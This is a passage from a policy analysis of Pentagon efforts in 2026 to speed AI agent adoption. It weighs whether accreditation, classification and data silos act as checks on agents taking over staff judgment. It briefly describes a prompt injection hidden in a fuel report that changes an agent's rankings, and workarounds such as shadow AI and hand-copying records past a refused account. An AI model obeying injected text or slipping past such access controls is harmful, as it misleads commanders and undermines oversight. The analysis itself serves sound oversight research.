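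President Trump adopted the argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also required rigorous testing and evaluation, held commanders accountable for lawful use, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods. He did not say which barriers are unnecessary, and Hegseth had listed testing itself as a blocker five months earlier. By October, officials had extended the argument to classification. In the memo behind the Pentagon's AI classification pilot, they call outdated procedures "dysfunction" that endangers the mission, Lawrence reports.

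Outside government, *The Last Supper Is Over* (Sankar, 2026) makes the supporters' case most forthrightly. Sankar, a Palantir executive, complains that the Pentagon took 18 months to approve OpenAI's technology even for unclassified work, and that offices hoard data "to protect their fiefs". Sankar sees the thousands of rules that the department has imposed on itself as the main obstacle, and says the Board exists to say no to the bureaucracy rather than to the people who build things, as other oversight bodies do. Palantir has an interest in faster sales, but it could also lose from easier approval, which would help rivals that, unlike Palantir, don't own an approved platform.

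Support for faster adoption extends beyond the administration and its suppliers. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) are former Pentagon officials, one of whom ran its AI office. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, they argue that the race with China depends on which military adopts AI widely, and that choosing between fast adoption and responsible use is a "false dichotomy." They cite a program to connect command centers across the services, in which military users worked directly with engineers. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and reached commands around the world six months later. They credit the Pentagon's existing rules on human oversight with guarding against catastrophe, so they want speed within those rules. In August 2025, they objected that the Pentagon had moved its AI office under research and engineering, which they expected to create new bureaucratic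 barriers. Hegseth later put the Barrier Removal Board under the same part of the Pentagon.

### Why approvals take so long

Hegseth and Sankar mostly blame bureaucracy. Carroll, a Space Force major, gives a fuller explanation, in which delays occur even though most of the people involved behave sensibly. Carroll's study follows a fictional program manager who wants to field a commercial swarm of AI-enabled drones with Air Force, Army and Navy units.

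Authorizing officials are scarce. One official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year. Officials are likely to prioritize established programs with steady funding. A new company therefore tends to wait longest, and its program manager has the strongest motive to look for a lenient official.

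After finding an official, the manager has to learn what that official wants. Some officials keep their forms on internal websites that require special credentials. Others mark blank templates as controlled information, or store unclassified paperwork only on classified networks. Companies need to know the requirements to price the work, but three of the five weapons programs reviewed in 2021 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had left the cybersecurity process requirements out of their contracts at signing. Contractors told the auditors that they could not tell what the government wanted from an instruction to "comply with the RMF" (the Risk Management Framework). Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, more than half of which lost time waiting for credentials or access to a website.

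The officials' incentives help explain why this persists. An official who approves a system may have to answer for it if an intruder later breaks in, but does nothing wrong by asking for one more document, and the program pays for the extra work. Carroll finds that nobody holds officials accountable for the consequences of a delay, although Congress has begun to change that in the defense law for fiscal 2026. Program managers have the opposite bias, because their superiors judge them on delivering visible features on time, and nobody gets credit for preventing a breach. The Pentagon separated the two roles so that security would not give way to cost and schedule. As a result, nobody has the job of weighing the risk of a breach against the risk of delay.

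Reciprocity ought to spare programs some of this work. In Carroll's example, an Army official agrees to read the Air Force's package on the drones, but struggles with its format, prefers different controls and a different assessment method, and declines to approve the system. The manager could wait for the Pentagon's chief information officer to settle the dispute, but units need the drones, so the manager builds a new package for the Army. The manager has to prepare more packages as more units want the drones.

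The delay does not reliably improve security either. Carroll reports that assessors routinely demand documents about physical hardware for software that runs in the cloud. The study's term for such work is "compliance theater", meaning that people complete checklists without finding or understanding the risks.

Carroll found no reliable timing figures, so the study is qualitative. Those involved even disagree about when the process starts. Program managers count from the award of the contract, officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they receive clear requirements. Carroll's most useful finding is that the early steps, from finding an official to agreeing on the controls, take up a disproportionate share of the time for newcomers, but this rests on practitioners' recollections, and Carroll calls the timeline illustrative. The benefits of the process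 are just as hard to measure, since a break-in that a control prevented leaves little trace. The study therefore makes a good case that the process wastes effort, but it cannot show how much security the Pentagon would lose by cutting the process.

The Board can fix some of these problems by waiving rules, such as those that require redundant forms, but waivers cannot supply more officials who understand AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the barriers the Pentagon has cleared were "long overdue for removal", but say the Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem" because the Pentagon is short of engineers, computing power and usable data. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects.

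### What Carroll would change

Carroll makes five recommendations:

- Agencies should publish which official may approve what, and which controls are critical, so that a company knows the requirements before it bids.
- Officials should require security paperwork in a standard machine-readable format, which software could check and other offices could reuse.
- Once a system meets the critical controls, its program should pay for AI red teams, which are agents that continuously attack the system to find weaknesses. These would replace the rest of the checklist.
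- Agencies should try out agents that collect existing security assessments for reuse.
- For defined classes of system that meet the critical controls, an ATO from any military or intelligence official should allow use across the services. Contractors and program managers should also carry cybersecurity report cards from one job to the next.

The last proposal would exempt missions and platforms on a "no list", which would still need their own review. Carroll's examples are nuclear command and control, next-generation piloted fighters, nuclear submarines, and old, unmodernized systems. Officials would have to lobby to add a system to the list. Carroll also rejects a more radical recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to skip the compliance requirements before fielding and make companies pay if something goes wrong. In Carroll's view, a financial penalty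 cannot repair the damage once an unassessed system has exposed sensitive data.

The examples on the "no list" do not include software for planning or targeting. In Carroll's story, the drone swarm passes from the Air Force to the Army and Navy under the new rule, and Agent Network could presumably spread in the same way. The red-team proposal would also shift judgments about a system's security from people toward agents, whose assessments officials would rely on. Carroll acknowledges the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and wants compliance staff to retrain as auditors of these agents. Carroll defends the proposal by arguing that the present system has a similar weakness, because assessors already rely on checklists for technology they do not understand.

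### Whether China's military is held back too

Much of the urgency comes from beliefs about how quickly rivals are adopting military AI. Trump wrote that competitors had kept deploying it, with little regard for human oversight, while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. Plumb and Horowitz likewise described Chinese adoption as accelerating. If China's military has the same trouble with closed databases and slow approvals, the United States has time to be more careful than Hegseth allows.

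Chinese specialists describe similar problems with data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discuss obstacles. Most of the writers were military researchers, defense engineers or academics. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data was still on paper and seldom digitized, which introduced errors and kept other parts of the force from using it. Others complained that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) kept poor track of its data and had difficulty sharing it across services and systems. The PLA also lacks combat data, since China has not fought a war in over four decades. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead.

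Hegseth lists testing among the blockers, but several of the Chinese writers see the lack of sound testing as an obstacle to using AI at all, because people will not trust a system that nobody can properly evaluate.

Bresnick acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Many of the authors had no access to secret programs, and those who did were unlikely to write about them. Censorship may also have removed some criticism. However, Bresnick counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This method could make the problems look larger than they were. The articles also predate the current generation of AI agents.

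Newer evidence suggests that China's military is in more of a hurry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software that would predict political events or match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. The PLA wants such software partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers, which may give it an extra reason to let machines take over staff judgments. Most of the requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA is experimenting rapidly. The paper concludes that China's pace should push American leaders to reform how they buy technology.

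A request for bids shows what the PLA wants, but not whether the product worked or how long the supplier waited for permission to connect it to a secret network. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some powerful Chinese institutions back the PLA's use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while others are skeptical. Data silos and local protectionism also persist in China's wider AI effort, according to the University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment*.

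The comparison that matters most for AI agents is missing. It would cover how the PLA separates its secret networks, who approves software for them, and how long approval takes. The writers Bresnick studied worried about cyberattacks and data sharing, but the study has little on secrecy rules. Outsiders may learn even less in future, because Chinese regulators tightened control of online information about the military in February 2025, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Given how secretive the Chinese state is, it probably restricts software's access to military secrets, but this is a guess.

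China's military therefore probably faces data barriers too, and it is unproven that it avoids similar approval barriers. Hegseth's argument can still hold, because if both militaries are slow, the first to speed up gains an advantage. But a military is justified in taking less risk to extend a lead than to avoid falling behind.

### Flaws that wait for approval

Waiting is also dangerous, which is the best reply to the charge that removing the barriers is reckless. Software becomes less safe after its review as people find new flaws in it, and each fix may have to go through the same queue as the original.

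Suppose the planning agent's company discovers that a sentence hidden in a fuel report can change which unit the agent ranks first, and writes a fix within a day. If the authorizing official's staff consider the fix a significant change, it may wait for months. Meanwhile the agent keeps running with a flaw that an enemy may find. Carroll's drone manager must either install an update and ask forgiveness later or leave the operators without it. Carroll also quotes an Amazon Web Services employee who says lengthy approvals can hinder the company from bringing more secure designs to its government clouds. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who think the Pentagon is deploying AI it cannot evaluate, partly agree. They write that when models change every few months, the version under review is often obsolete before it is approved.

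The most serious claim comes from a former intelligence officer, whom Carroll quotes from a podcast interview with Bryon Kroger. The officer believed that software "was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", and said that critical fixes for known problems had been ready but waiting for an ATO. This is one person's testimony, and Carroll does not identify the incident, the fault or the fix. The study's conclusion is more cautious, saying that civilians "may have died" because of delayed fixes.

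Even without that case, the argument is persuasive for repairs to software already in use, because holding back a tested fix leaves users exposed to a known fault. It is weaker for Hegseth's 30-day target. A new AI model may remove some of the old one's faults, but it can also bring new, undiscovered ones, and 30 days is a short time to look for them.

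## The case for keeping the barriers as a safeguard

The delays that frustrate Hegseth also keep unproven systems away from secret data, and some writers think this is worth the delay. Most of them are writing about cybersecurity, procurement law or industrial accidents rather than AI agents taking over staff work. Anyone who defends the barriers as a check on machine judgment therefore has to borrow their arguments and check how well they apply to AI agents.

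### Designed and incidental safeguards

Governments did not design the three limits to restrain autonomous machines. The Pentagon's main instruction on ATOs, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), deals with cybersecurity risk and leaves "user or functionality testing" to another instruction. The Pentagon's policy on cross-domain transfers likewise concerns "information security risk".

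Even if the limits were not meant to restrain machines, they may well do so as a side effect. When the maintenance office refuses the planning agent an account, it may be thinking only of who could see its records, but an officer still has to work out which trucks can go.

Because this safeguard is incidental, nobody has the job of checking that it works. It applies where data might leak, which may not be where human judgment matters, such as when the planning agent starts ranking units. Officials can also remove it for good reasons without noticing that they have removed a safeguard. For example, a better filter between the secret and unclassified networks improves security, but it also makes it easier for agents to act without a person in between.

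Researchers could test whether the limits restrain autonomy as a side effect by following the same agent in two headquarters, one where it runs on an approved platform with shared data and one where it needs its own authority to operate (ATO) and the consent of each data owner. After a year, they would compare which tasks officers had handed to the agent and how often officers changed its drafts. If the limits do restrain autonomy, officers in the more restricted headquarters should have kept more of the decisions, especially at steps that need a new permission, such as sending orders. If both staffs had stopped questioning the agent's ranking by then, the limits would have done little beyond protecting data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

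### A named official who accepts the risk

An ATO makes one official answerable for a system's risks. *An introduction to ATOs*, a guide on the federal website Digital.gov, describes the authorizing official as signing a memo that accepts those risks and as "personally liable" for them. In practice, this presumably means that the official's career is at stake rather than their savings. Under the Department of Defense instruction, authorizing officials must have relevant expertise in the technology, and their annual performance evaluations cover these duties.

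This matters for AI agents because it is often unclear who is responsible for what they do. If the planning agent sends fuel to the wrong unit, the company can blame the staff's instructions, the program manager can blame the company's model, and the officer who signed the order can blame the agent's draft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, argues that divided responsibility can support effective checks when each role is clear, but becomes a vulnerability when no one's role covers an activity with serious consequences. An authorizing official fills one such gap, but only for security.

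The signature also gives security staff some power over people who would rather ignore them. In Carroll's drone example, the ATO is the official's "sole leverage to enforce cybersecurity". The company resists an expensive redesign, and the units that will fly the drones see security features as a hindrance. The units' view is reasonable, since they are far more likely to suffer from a slow network or broken software than from a targeted cyberattack, but it means that few users would ask for security if it were left to them.

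Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), in *Stewards of Mission Risk*, see the role as more important and call the authorizing official a "mission-risk executive". All three held senior positions in the Pentagon's computer security or IT, and Letteer was the Marine Corps' authorizing official, so they know the job but are not neutral about its importance. On their view, an official might reasonably use the security review to deliberately limit the planning agent's autonomy, by signing its ATO only if an officer sends every order by hand.

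The main weakness of this argument is that a signature identifies who accepted the risk without showing that the signer understood it. Carroll found that assessments range from physical audits of a system to approval over the phone. Overloaded officials often lack deep knowledge of each system, so they take complete and familiar documents as a sign of a careful program. They more readily approve a package that "looks right", however secure the system is. Officials also lose most of their leverage once they sign, because many return to a system only when its ATO expires. A planning agent could change a great deal in that time. The argument is therefore a stronger case for giving authorizing officials fewer systems and more expertise than for keeping the current process.

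### Waivers and the people left to judge them

The Barrier Removal Board can waive many reviews without the authorizing official's agreement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, objects more to the change in who has to justify what than to any particular waiver. She argues in *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) that Hegseth's memorandum turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception".

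Suppose the planning agent's company wants to install a new AI model, and the headquarters normally tests each new model for two weeks. If the trial is the default, the company waits for the result unless it can give a good reason to skip the trial. If the trial is an exception, the testers have to justify the two-week delay before they know what the trial would find.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the same reversal in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, which in effect removes any company restriction that goes beyond the law. Under that default, oversight has to be "justified, negotiated, and then defended operationally once the tool is in use". Defending it may be the hardest part, because by then a staff depends on the tool.

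Tillipman also argues that the Pentagon is giving its officials more discretion while losing the people who could use it well. To waive a test sensibly, somebody has to know what the test would have caught and whether anything else would catch it. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs are thinning the acquisition workforce that has this knowledge, and Tillipman expects the problem to get worse as the workforce shrinks. In Kirkland's *Professor* (2026), an interview for the trade site WashingtonExec, Tillipman noted that the memorandum does not mention compensating controls for the waivers, meaning other safeguards to make up for the ones the Board removes.

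One good reply is that the baseline was already negotiable, since Carroll found that what a program must do to get an ATO depends partly on the official's personality. A board that waives a rule for everyone might be fairer than dozens of private bargains. Another good reply is that the staff shortage weakens both sides, because an office with too few people to judge waivers also has too few for thorough reviews.

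The Pentagon also says it is replacing some reviews rather than only waiving them. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* that continuous monitoring would replace periodic compliance checks. That would suit AI agents, which change often. But the government has formally required continuous monitoring since 2014, and Carroll reports that programs rarely achieve it, partly because it competes for the same few staff. The plan Davies describes therefore faces the shortage that Tillipman describes.

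Congress has written some oversight into statute, so the Board cannot override it. The defense law for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Tillipman is writing about the integrity of procurement, but it seems fair to extend the argument to autonomy creep. Creep happens because nobody has to justify the next small handover of judgment, and a rule that makes the cautious side justify itself will speed it up. On the other hand, a waiver is at least a decision by identifiable people. If the Board published its waivers, or just kept a good list of them, Congress could see which checks had been removed. It cannot see that when staff quietly stop reading to the bottom of a ranking.

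### What one account can take

The most vivid evidence for separating data comes from leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand battlefield reports from the secret network and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning could get the cables without breaking in because the State Department had put them in a database that military users of the network could search. Military prosecutors showed that Manning had used Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically.

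In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, took a huge collection of top-secret documents. The House Intelligence Committee later put the number at 1.5 million, though others dispute that count. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that he had used cheap software to collect them. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets about the war in Ukraine on Discord, a chat service for gamers. The FBI arrested him in 2023. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence his job did not require and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

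None of the three held a senior post, but all had clearances and working logins on accredited networks, so the damage depended mainly on how much their accounts could access. After Manning's leak, the State Department disconnected its database from the secret network, restoring an earlier data silo.

An AI agent with the same access could collect about as much as these insiders did. Wget follows links and saves what it finds. An agent can do that and also read the files, pick out the important ones and summarize them. It is less like the insiders in how it could get secrets out. Manning carried discs out of the building, while an agent on the secret network needs a connection to a less classified network or a person to copy its output.

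Agents also differ from human leakers in motive. Manning and Snowden leaked because of their views about the government's conduct, and the threat of prison might have deterred someone like them. A prompt injection could make an agent misuse its access even if it had no grievance, and the threat of prison would not deter it. An enemy could do this by getting a document in front of the agent, without recruiting anyone. Copies of one agent in many headquarters would also share its weaknesses, whereas Teixeira's leaks on Discord did not mean that his colleagues would leak too. The number of users could become very large. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that the question was how to scale AI-enabled, data-centric warfighting to over three million users.

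Administrators can restrict agents tightly without offending anybody, which is an advantage over human insiders. They can limit the planning agent to a few folders, cap the number of files it opens in an hour, and shut it off if it exceeds the cap. It is less certain that they will. In 2025, an Army security memo warned that a prototype command system gave every authorized user access to all its applications and data. Hegseth's order to share data also covers making it centrally available for AI training and analysis, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

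Separation has also led to deaths. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. The government responded by sharing more widely, which gave Manning access to the State Department's cables. Anyone who defends data silos as protection against such leaks has to accept some risk that agencies will again fail to share what they know about an attack.

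The leaks also provide little evidence about autonomy. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira did their damage by reading and copying, and none of them altered a target list or an order. Their cases strongly support limits on what one account can read, but they support limits on write access only by extension. If one account can do this much harm by reading, it seems unwise to let one account change records just as widely.

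### How errors spread in connected systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents covers changes as well as leaks. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems are prone to disaster when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways their operators do not expect. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, with little slack in which to stop it. When a system has both properties, small errors that would be harmless individually can combine and defeat the safety devices. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, gives his conclusion that a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety".

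Suppose a clerk types 50,000 liters of fuel instead of 5,000. If the planning agent only writes a summary, an officer may notice that the figure is far too high for a small unit. If the agent can also post orders, it moves the unit to the bottom of the resupply ranking and sends its trucks elsewhere. A maintenance agent then finds no trucks due at the unit and books its mechanics onto other work, and an operations agent treats both records as confirmation that the unit is fully supplied. By the time anyone complains, three databases reflect the error. If the maintenance office had insisted on a weekly spreadsheet, a person would have had several days to catch it.

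Perrow applied the theory directly to the military in *Difficulties with Network Centric Warfare*, which discussed the Pentagon's plans in the early 2000s to link sensors, weapons and headquarters so that everyone would share the same picture. Perrow foresaw "the fog of war being replaced by the fog of systems" and saw some merit in "stovepipes", separate systems that cannot communicate with one another. They let different organizations try different solutions, and they protect junior commanders from generals who would otherwise interfere in details. A single merged system is harder to change and gives an enemy "a big, single target". *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, a draft article by Perrow (2008), similarly argued that faulty code threatens critical infrastructure most when the architecture is integrated rather than modular.

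Because enemies could also damage the military's stovepipes, Perrow did not conclude that it should leave them alone. He also warns in the essay that cobbling stovepipes together makes each one less useful locally and creates more ways for errors to interact unexpectedly. This warning applies to half-finished reforms, such as giving an agent logins to a dozen old databases, each with its own units and abbreviations. The essay's evidence is weaker than its theory. Its main example is a 1999 exercise in California in which troops with cheap walkie-talkies beat troops whose networked screens were too complicated to use, which is more about clumsy equipment than about errors spreading.

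Some writers have extended the theory to military AI. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes an AI governance expert's prediction that normal accidents will be "particularly acute in military AI applications". But the claim that accreditation, classification and data silos protect a headquarters from its AI agents is an inference from such work. Perrow did mention "intelligent agents" in the essay on network warfare, but meant things like internet routers and the equipment that balances loads on a power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to an AI deployment must describe the actual interactions. For Agent Network, this would mean knowing which systems its agents can write to, which the Pentagon's announcement left out.

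The political scientist Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), seriously complicates the case for keeping the barriers. Sagan compared Perrow's theory with a more optimistic one, which holds that organizations with enough expertise and discipline can run dangerous technology reliably. He found that the record was closer to Perrow's view and that added safeguards could themselves cause accidents. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland, which had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. The Air Force had been keeping a bomber in the air near Thule so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base was under attack or its equipment had failed. If the plane had hit the radar, the safeguard itself would have cut off contact and left no crew in the air to explain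 why.

The barriers around AI agents can backfire in similar ways. An officer who retypes a figure from one network into another may introduce the error that the separation was supposed to contain. Carroll describes security teams that ask for administrative access to applications they do not fully understand, and could then accidentally cause the outages they are meant to prevent. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that applies accident theories to AI, says that decentralization reduces coupling but increases complexity. Data silos therefore reduce one of Perrow's two dangers but increase the other.

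Separation between people can also be deadly. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software's clock became inaccurate when the system ran for long periods. Specialists had developed a fix but did not prioritize it because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause. Ding blames the distance between the soldiers and the programmers.

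Dhahran is a reason to connect soldiers with programmers, but it does not justify connecting every database. A headquarters could keep the planning agent out of the orders system and still let its logistics officers talk directly to the company that builds the agent.

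## The case that the barriers delay agents but do not govern them

On this view, accreditation, classification and data silos affect when an agent reaches a headquarters, but have little effect on how much of the staff's judgment it takes over once it is there. For example, a logistics staff's planning agent stays out of the orders system only while an official refuses to connect it. That refusal may be due to a missing form rather than any concern about who should decide where the fuel goes.

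### Security reviews and capability evaluations

An agent can let an intruder into the network, give bad advice, or give advice that officers pass on without thinking. Accreditation addresses the first of these risks. Kane and Chaudhry separate accreditation from capability evaluation because the two "answer fundamentally different questions". Accrediting officials decide whether a system would endanger the network, while evaluators find out whether it does what the company claims.

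The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) also sets no performance expectations for AI systems and describes authorizing officials as "not responsible for model performance". It does tell teams to include the model's test results in the security package, and officials to consider performance when they weigh risks. A diligent official could therefore turn down an inaccurate agent, but the guide sets no minimum accuracy.

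A system can be secure enough for a military network and still be mediocre at its job. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Those figures date from 2024, when Maven was already in military use, and they cover object recognition, which is a different task from writing supply plans. Less is public about the performance of GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff have used commercial AI tools since December 2025. Fortune (2026) judged that the quality of the work was still an open question, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates.

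A refusal is an equally poor guide to an agent's autonomy. In Carroll's drone example, the official returns the package after months because a document is missing, although nobody has found the system insecure. Suppose two companies offer agents to the logistics staff. A start-up's agent only summarizes fuel reports, while a large contractor's agent ranks the units, drafts the orders and posts them. The contractor's agent inherits most of its security controls from an approved platform and could be running within weeks. The start-up needs a new authorization, which Kane and Chaudhry say can take twelve to eighteen months, so its agent would wait longer even though it takes over less of the staff's work.

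Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional accreditation the default for AI models that change quickly, but keep capability evaluation as an independent check that nobody may relax. In their view, a model that has never demonstrated its accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell". Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for warning about AI than for promoting its faster adoption, so a supplier's impatience does not explain the proposal. A Carnegie Endowment paper likewise urges the Pentagon to accept more risk but wants testing, evaluation and oversight "modernized, not eliminated". Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the military's existing measures of technological readiness miss factors specific to AI. They propose a separate scale for an AI system's reliability,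 safety and suitability for combat.

Even a good capability evaluation may not show whether a person still decides. Officers have less reason to check an agent that is nearly always right, so accuracy could speed up autonomy creep. Kane and Chaudhry propose testing each new version of a model for invented facts and prompt injection. They also propose experiments on how closely operators scrutinize its output at wartime speed. Only these experiments directly address who is deciding.

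### Creep through approved changes

After an agent is approved, the main protection against creep is the rule that significant changes go back for review. The Department of Defense requires programs to start or update the process for "significant system modifications". Its instruction gives engineering changes as an example and refers readers to a guidance website for the rest. According to the AI guide, a model does not need its own ATO, but the infrastructure it runs on does. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization. Security staff must still check that the model brings no unacceptable cybersecurity risk, and the authorizing official makes the final decision.

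Civilian agencies have had a more detailed scheme under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. FedRAMP was replacing its rules in 2026, but the older version shows how security officials assess changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* quotes NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Routine patches need no approval. Adding a model to an approved AI service needs a review, but counts as a lesser change if it sends no customer data to a new service. An AI feature that handles customer data in a new way falls in the most serious category. Officials sort changes by their effect on data and the security work involved, so moving a decision from a person to a machine does not make a change more serious.

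The table applies the Pentagon's guidance to a plausible year in the life of the planning agent. A careful official could demand more.

| Change to the agent | Likely security review | What officers may stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the AI model | A security check of the model, usually without a new ATO | Nothing at first, though the agent may behave differently |
| The agent gets read access to truck repair records | The data owner's consent and a security agreement between the two systems | Looking up which trucks can drive |
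| The staff tells the agent to rank units by need | Probably none | Arguing about who gets fuel first |
| The staff tells the agent to draft the order | Probably none | Working out the plan themselves |
| The agent gets write access to the orders system | The system owner's consent and a security agreement | Reading every order before it goes out |

The ranking and the draft shift a good deal of judgment to the agent, yet the staff can make both changes just by typing a new instruction in plain English. Access to the repair records gets more attention, although looking up trucks is clerical work. The security agreements could provide some control. The guide requires them to set out how the systems interact and the authorities for that interaction, so the owner of the orders system could insist that an officer approve each order, but only if the owner thought to do so.

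Carroll points out that the same software needs a separate ATO for a different mission, which limits creep between missions, such as from fuel to casualty evacuation. But summarizing fuel reports and drafting fuel orders are both logistics, and a program manager could honestly call them the same mission.

Program managers have long had reasons to define "significant" narrowly. In a comment on draft federal guidance, included in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), Walter Houser complained that many people had come to consider no change significant, "largely to avoid reauthorization". Houser wrote that others might put off valuable upgrades for the same reason. This is one practitioner's remark, but Carroll describes much the same choice 17 years later.

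Under newer forms of approval, officials will review software less often. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization to operate (ATO), in which officials approve the process for building and testing software instead of each version. Carroll reports that the unit could then release tested updates without a new authorization for each one, and that in 2024 the Pentagon set criteria for other programs to do the same. This is a sensible way to get repairs to users, but it also removes an occasion when an official might have noticed that a summarizing tool had begun to write orders.

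Approved platforms already cover a wide range of work. When GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth gave examples of what AI could do, from drafting correspondence to analyzing drone footage, according to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). The Pentagon has since added a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, including planning and logistics, with "additional features sequenced over time", according to a department statement quoted in Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own tools inside Maven to combine personnel, equipment and property data.

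Some staffs already use AI for drafting. Lt. Col. Crystal Hines, chief logistics officer of the 1st Armored Division, says in the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge* that AI writes first drafts of operation orders and saves about five days of preparation. This does not prove that officers are gradually handing their thinking to AI, because the time saved may all have been typing and formatting.

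In an account from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order. The tool only wrote up the officers' plan, but the draft might have looked much the same if the tool had read the reports and devised the plan itself. If the data and connections were also the same, a security review would give officials little reason to treat the two uses differently.

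### Unapproved tools and hand-copied data

Some people use unapproved AI tools instead of waiting for approval. Security officials call these tools "shadow AI". In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that such tools could leak data, and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

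Few military cases are documented. One is that of the Accenture contractor who linked an agent to a secure Pentagon network. There is also a second-hand account from an expert quoted by ITPro, who recalls reports that Pentagon staff used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days before anyone blocked it. A civilian case is better documented. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency blocked ChatGPT, but its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, used it for work under a temporary exception. His use was authorized, but it suggests that a block is easier to get around from the top of an organization.

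No public survey seems to measure how many military staff use unapproved tools. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which none of the Pentagon decision-makers surveyed reported getting an authorization in under six months.

The growth of GenAI.mil is indirect evidence of how people behaved before they had an approved tool. Under Secretary Emil Michael counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. Before the platform opened, Michael said, "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The unclear rules may have kept more than a million people from using AI at work, or many of them may have been using public chatbots without being counted. Michael also attributed the growth to people's familiarity with chatbots outside work, which fits either explanation. If the rules did hold people back, they were an effective delay, but one that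 ended within six months.

Data can also get around a barrier. Suppose the maintenance office refuses to give the planning agent an account, but a captain who is allowed to read the repair records exports them every morning and saves them in the agent's folder. The captain spends some time on this each day and the agent gets its data a few hours late, but the agent's role in the plan is the same as if it had an account. The maintenance office doesn't know that software is now choosing trucks from its records, and its log lists only the captain.

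Unapproved tools are a bigger problem on unclassified networks. Public chatbots cannot be reached from the secret network, and an officer who carried secret reports to one would risk prison. The barriers around classified planning are therefore probably much harder to evade than the GenAI.mil figures might suggest.

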